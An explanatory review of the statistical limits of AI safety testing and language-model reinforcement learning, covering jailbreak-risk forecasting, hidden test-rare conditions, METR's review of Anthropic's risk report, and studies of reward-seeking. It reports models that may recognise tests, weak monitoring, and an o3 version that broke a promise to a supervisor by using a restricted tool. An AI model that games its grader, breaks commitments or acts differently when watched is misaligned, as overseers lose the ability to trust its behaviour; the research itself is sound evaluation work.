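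Their method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest success probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds one time in 10⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10². The exponent has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 succeeds one time in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 succeeds 32% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

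They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

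In another experiment, system prompts told a model to act as an assistant in various jobs, and multiple-choice questions offered it a chance to seek power or avoid shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option, forecasts of the highest probability it would give that option were off by 14 percentage points on average. Answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what a model does in longer tasks.

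Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These forecasts are consistent with the rule of three because they use more information and an extra assumption. The evaluator has to measure small probabilities, either by sampling each prompt hundreds of times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. The extra assumption is that the highest probabilities keep following the same curve. Jones and colleagues tested this for up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests spans six. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which a determined attacker can easily make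 false.

### Evaluating a policy from another policy's record

Running a new policy may be too dangerous, for example when it chooses medical treatments, so the evaluator may have only records of runs under an older policy. Importance weighting is the classic way to use these records. The evaluator weights each run by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would choose them. The evaluator then multiplies each run's total reward by its weight and averages the results. In expectation, this average equals the new policy's value.

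The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know or estimate them, and the method works even if the environment has hidden states, as long as the old policy's choices depended only on recorded information.

This works well for a single decision. If the old policy gave a drug to 10% of patients and the new one gives it to everyone, patients who got the drug have a weight of 10 and the others 0. A record of 1,000 patients provides about as much information as 100 trials of the new policy.

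When a run involves several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one takes the first action 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per step, reaching 22 after 10 steps, about 220,000 after 40, and about 2 × 10¹³ after 100. For scores between 0 and 1 and a standard error of 0.05, the evaluator may need 88 million recorded runs of 40 steps. Running the new policy itself would take at most 100 runs to reach the same standard error.

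A few runs with very large weights dominate the average, and a record of ordinary size usually contains none of them. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier, but when rewards are positive, it also biases the estimate downward by an amount the evaluator can't determine from the record.

Without further assumptions, no other method avoids the exponential growth. Suppose a record of random runs on the 40-step lock without a display is used to evaluate a new policy that always plays one particular sequence. In one environment this sequence opens the lock, and in the other no sequence does. Records from the two environments can't be told apart unless they include that sequence, and a record needs about 7.6 × 10¹¹ runs to have even a 50% chance of including it. With fewer runs, any estimate will often be wrong by at least half the maximum score in one of the two environments.

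Visible states can remove the problem. A robot that acts at random in the three rooms almost never advances 40 times in a row, but it spends about a quarter of its time even in the workshop, the room it occupies least. A record of 1,000 steps therefore contains, on average, more than 100 examples of each action in each room, which is enough to estimate the value of "always advance" with the plug-in method.

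Visible states are no help if the record rarely reaches the important ones, as with random runs of the combination lock.

According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluator often doesn't know which policy produced the record and must also estimate the weights. When coverage is poor, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises reporting a range for the value of the policy being evaluated and collecting more data before deploying it. For long tasks, a valid range may include almost every possible score.

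### A condition that is rare in tests

A test can also mislead when real use differs from it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave well except under a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. This can happen without deception. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows a lot.

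If the condition occurs in each test with probability q, the chance that it never occurs in m independent tests is (1 − q)^m. For q = 10⁻⁴ and m = 5,000, this is 61%.

Suppose it snows on half of the customer's drives, and the car is either safe everywhere or fails on every snowy drive. Its true failure rate for this customer is then either 0 or 0.5. If no test drive included snow, both cars produced the same data, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. Whatever that estimate is, its errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.5. This happens 61% of the time, so for one of the cars the expected error is at least 0.61 × 0.25, or 0.15. Srivastava's theorem has the same form with a constant half as large:

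expected error ≥ (frequency in use × extra loss / 4) × (1 − q)^m.

The extra loss, which is 1 for the car, is how much worse the model does under the condition. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. If the car failed on only one snowy drive in ten, it would take 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

These are ordinary numbers of tests for a company that can automate them, but the evaluator usually doesn't know q. If q is zero, no number of tests is enough.

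An evaluator who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow. Choosing tests deliberately stops helping when the evaluator doesn't know where to look. Srivastava models this with a condition scattered at random over a share q of all possible inputs, so every new query has the same chance of meeting it, whichever input the evaluator chooses. But such a condition is, on average, just as rare in use, so the theorem's lower bound on the error is at most q/4, or 0.000025 in the example. The large blind spot arises when something makes the condition more common in use than in tests, such as the weather, a different group of users, or a model that detects when it is being tested.

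The theorem compares two models chosen to be hard to tell apart, and Srivastava notes that it doesn't imply trained models typically behave like this. The theorem assumes the unsafe model gives no sign of the problem outside the hidden condition. A real car that fails in snow might also do slightly worse in heavy rain, which would warn an attentive evaluator. The theorem also assumes the evaluator sees only the model's outputs and has no data from real use.

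### What more access could add

Srivastava considers an evaluator who has a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the hidden condition holds. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. If the probe flags half of the inputs from real use, the evaluator can correct for its errors and estimate that the condition holds in (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8, or 50%, of them.

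The same probe is almost useless on test inputs, because it flags 10.008% of them when q is 10⁻⁴ and 10% when q is zero, and telling these apart takes more than ten million inputs. Srivastava's result for probes therefore assumes samples from real use. In the example, an evaluator with such samples would encounter the condition half the time even without a probe, and could often see the failures in the outputs. So a large part of the improvement comes from the data rather than from access to the model's internals. The paper's formula for how many samples a probe needs is also unreliable, because the proof contains an algebra mistake in the step that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors.

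A good probe could still be useful if it detected the condition before the model did any harm, or if the failures were hard to see from outside. Someone would first have to build the probe and measure its accuracy, which normally requires examples of the condition.

Data that only resemble real use can also help estimate an average. If they differ from real use in at most 5% of cases, the estimated failure rate is off by at most 5 percentage points, plus sampling error. That margin is too large to test for a failure that should happen less than once in a million tasks.

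### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of language models face all of these problems at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company did not intend. It distinguishes misalignment that appears in most situations from misalignment that depends on context, which is much like Srivastava's hidden condition. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than expected. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

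METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

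This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it depended on the company's own account of its tests. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to limit harm from problems its tests miss. The company had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

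In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. This time METR had access to extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

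An argument from limited capabilities partly avoids the problem of hidden conditions. Evaluators may be unable to measure how often a model would attempt something catastrophic in situations that tests don't cover. But if each attempt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the risk is at most a thousandth of that unknown frequency. Evaluators can estimate the chance of success by asking the model to try, provided that it doesn't deliberately underperform. The estimate is of little use for the next, more capable model, for which the unknown frequency may matter much more.

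## What the bounds say about training language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its writing is easy to describe as an MDP. The state is all the text so far, including the prompt. An action is the choice of the next token, and the transition function adds that token to the end. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person often scores only the finished answer, so the reward arrives at the last step.

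With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so the bound of SAH³/ε² episodes for an exploring agent is too large to be useful. Coverability doesn't help either if the policies can produce any text, because it then equals the number of possible answers.

When a language model only generates text, the learner knows the transitions exactly and they involve no chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this makes the problem statistically equivalent to choosing a whole answer in a single step. The learner only has to find out which answers earn a reward. An agent that also uses a browser or runs programs has a harder problem, because it can't always predict the results, which become part of the text.

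Training is feasible because it starts from a pre-trained model rather than random text. Pre-training teaches the model to predict large amounts of existing text, so it already gives good answers some probability.

### One success in 10,000 attempts

Pre-training removes nearly all of the search needed to solve a task. If the starting model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt, it needs 10,000 attempts on average for its first success, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. A program that chose tokens at random would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts to write one particular solution of 1,000 tokens.

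Every attempt scores 0 until the first success, so training has nothing to reinforce. Some training methods generate a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. With 16 answers per group, only 0.16% of the groups for this task contain a success. In the rest, every answer scores 0, so there is no basis for preferring one to another.

Information theory puts a limit on what scores can teach. A pass-fail score carries at most one bit per attempt on average, and much less when the result is easy to predict:

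| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 bits |

At a success rate of 0.01%, 10,000 attempts provide about 15 bits in total. Singling out one of N equally plausible policies takes log₂ N bits, so it takes at least log₂ N attempts. The actual number can be far higher. For example, the 40-step lock without a display requires only 40 bits, but opening it takes on the order of 10¹² attempts because each one provides almost no information.

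A written solution can carry far more information. With 100,000 possible tokens, the limit is 16.6 bits per token, or 16,600 bits for 1,000 tokens. Most tokens are predictable and carry much less. This is one reason to train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls this stage crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well.

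Lambert also gives figures for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. Pre-training used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then ran more than 100 million attempts on about 10,500 chips of the same type over four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time. One pass-fail score for each of 100 million attempts would carry at most 12.5 megabytes of information in total.

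Spreading 100 million attempts evenly over a million tasks gives each task 100 attempts. A task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99% chance of producing no successes. Such a task becomes useful for training only if practice on other tasks first raises its success rate. At a rate of 1%, the first success takes 100 attempts on average instead of 10,000.

### What the starting model has to cover

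Foster and colleagues study how far a better algorithm could reduce these numbers. In their framework, the learner receives prompts, samples answers from a model and obtains rewards only for the answers it selects. They count samples and rewards separately. A sample takes only computing time, while a reward may require a person's judgement or a long check of a proof.

The goal is a policy that has high reward after subtracting a KL penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Foster and colleagues also assume that d features describe each answer and differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are linear in these features.

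The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which the best policy under this penalty increases the starting model's probability of any answer to any prompt. In the example with one success in 10,000 attempts, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.05. The best policy then succeeds almost every time, so C is about 10,000. This holds even if there are many differently worded correct answers, each with a tiny probability, because the best policy raises the probability of each by the same factor. C can therefore be moderate even when the number of possible answers is extremely large.

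A stronger penalty lowers C, but it also lowers the best policy's success rate. With β = 0.2, C is 146 and the best policy succeeds only 1.5% of the time.

Methods such as online DPO sample answers from the current model, score them and update the model. Because they don't choose answers for how informative they are, they may need about C rewards before they find a good answer. More precisely, with rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound is on the order of the smaller of C and e^(1/β). XPO, an earlier algorithm, adds an exploration bonus and needs only on the order of d²/ε² rewards, up to logarithmic factors, however poor the coverage. But nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time.

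Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage has to cost something. Unless an algorithm asks for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, in the worst case it must draw a number of samples of at least order

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)).

For β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the last two terms are both about 22,000, so a task with C = 10,000 takes on the order of 10,000 samples. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from any adjusted version of the model, not just the original.

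In the proof, the learner must find one good answer that the starting model rarely gives. An adjusted model gives this answer often only if the adjustment points in nearly the right direction in d-dimensional space. The learner can either search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears. Without good coverage, the learner can therefore still learn from few rewards, but not with little computing time.

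### Sampling many answers and scoring few

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of rewards low by sampling many answers that it never scores:

1. Sample pairs of answers to a prompt from the starting model. Skip a pair if the difference between its features resembles differences already in the collection. When a pair is sufficiently new, get both rewards, add the pair to the collection and move on to the next prompt.
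2. Fit a linear reward function to all the rewards so far.
3. For a new prompt, sample a comparison answer from the starting model. Then sample further answers and accept each with a probability proportional to e^(estimated reward/β). Treat the estimated difference from the comparison answer as zero wherever the collection doesn't cover it.
4. Get the rewards of the accepted answer and the comparison answer, add them to the data and return to step 2.
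5. After enough rounds, output one of the resulting policies at random.

The first step works because d features allow only a limited number of new directions. The learner can sample indefinitely without increasing the number of rewards it has to obtain.

The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and β = ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| C | Rewards, online DPO (lower bound) | Rewards, SpannerSampling (upper bound) | Samples, SpannerSampling (upper bound) |
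|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

In this comparison, SpannerSampling has an advantage only when coverage is poor, where it needs far fewer rewards. But even the smaller figure for its upper bound on samples is about 60 million times the 100 million attempts in Beam's training. That bound also grows with the square of the number of rewards, while the lower bound shows only that the number of samples must grow with C.

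SpannerSampling still requires a lot of computation after training. To answer a new prompt, the learned policy may have to sample on the order of C answers from the starting model and select one, so it would need about 10,000 answers when C is 10,000. Foster and colleagues prove that some such extra work is unavoidable in their setting, because no algorithm that explores only with adjusted models of the assumed form, and outputs such a model, can use both rewards and computing time efficiently.

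Exploring one token at a time can reduce the work required. Suppose a solution consists of 40 choices and the starting model makes each correctly half the time. The model then produces the whole solution with a probability of about 1 in 10¹², but the probability of each correct choice only has to double. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can replace C with a coefficient for single tokens if the best policy has the assumed linear form at every token and the learner can restart from partial answers, which is easy with text. The linear form is a strong assumption because it lets the learner judge partial answers from their features. Without it, exploring one token at a time would not make the lock any easier to open.

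### Measurements from training runs

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests how well measurements of the starting model predict the results of reinforcement learning. It uses an equation from population genetics, in which the average reward rises at a rate proportional to how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt. If all answers to a prompt score the same, training can't favor any of them.

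For a pass-fail task with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.01 at a rate of 0.01%, so the equation predicts that progress starts 50 times more slowly on the harder task.

The reward levels off at what the report calls the pass@k ceiling. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half one time in a million. Its average success rate is 5%, and its pass@100 is about 50%. Training can raise the success rate to about 50% by making the model reliable on the first half, but the other half provides almost no successes to reinforce.

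The Beam team fitted the equation's one constant on a single run and then predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, higher than that of predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone. This is consistent with the theory, in which the starting model's successes largely determine what training can achieve. But the theory's worst-case bounds could not have produced these predictions, which still leave about 38% of the variance in the gains unexplained.

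*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 8 models and 7 training algorithms, the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix during training was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, describing that component takes about 8,000 numbers, compared with 17 million for the whole matrix.

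This component also grew almost linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate the final weights from an early part of the run. That made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The published 2026 version extends the tests to 13 models and 10 algorithms.

Changes this simple would help explain why training needs far less data than the number of weights suggests. They also make Foster and colleagues' linear model look less unrealistic. But the learner doesn't know the right direction in advance, and finding it may still take many attempts. Neither set of results shows how the remaining error falls as the number of training problems grows, so they don't test the 1/ε² in the bounds.

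### Which reward has the model learned to pursue?

If two reward functions agree on all the training data, the data can't show which one a trained model pursues. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Developers can resolve this ambiguity by moving the coin during training.

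Doing what the user wants is harder to separate from doing what the grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores the model's answers. If the two differ on one task in 10,000, a million training tasks contain about 100 where they differ, and on each of those the model scores higher by doing what the grader rewards. Adding more tasks with the same kind of grader doesn't change this.

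*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to find out which one a model follows. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to measure this, because the model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since the model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested.

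They therefore train the belief into the model:

1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. Generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

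If the copy that learned that the grader rewards the first style uses that style more often, the model favors the grader's preference over users' preference. The two preferences must conflict because, in preliminary tests where the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, checks the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A model that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader much more than the original model did. Its average gap between copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

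Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

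| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned the grader rewards, so a good result under one grader, such as the 9%, is weak evidence of how it would behave under another.

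These results apply only to the tasks tested, and a model may seek reward in programming but not in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that differences between the documents other than the stated preferences influenced the models. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the measurements on o3, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward seeking.

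The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might treat approval as a goal in itself, or as a way to avoid changes to some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take several similar motivations seriously, and that their risks differ.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Training on more varied tasks is a common way to stop a model from relying on tricks that work in only a few places, but it may also make reward-seeking more common. Suppose there are 1,000 useful training updates, and each multiplies the odds of the strategy it reinforces by 1.01. In a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy such as reward-seeking can each benefit from all 1,000. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10, and its odds rise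 by about 10%. The general strategy still gets all 1,000 if everything the model learns about it carries over between environments. Its odds then rise about 21,000-fold, for example from 10,000 to 1 against to about 2 to 1 in favour.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. Each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader (reward-seeking) or does not. The kind that earns more reward becomes more common, both kinds improve with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage or improves fast enough to catch up.

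Reward-seeking becomes more likely to win as the number of environments grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs. In the simplest version with an initial advantage, a log-log plot of the number of environments needed against initial rarity is roughly a straight line.

The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help an attempt that involves reasoning about the grader. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort this reasoning takes. If reasoning about the grader only adds work on top of the ordinary skill, training may favour improving that skill instead. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.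 Varied training could therefore favour useful general skills, careful attention to instructions and reward-seeking all at once.

Which of these gains most has to be measured. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The Beam team did something similar for individual behaviours. They used only measurements of the starting model and the constant from one run to predict whether different reward functions would make a given misbehaviour more or less common. Such predictions require measuring how common the behaviour is at the start, which is difficult when it is too rare to appear in the sample.
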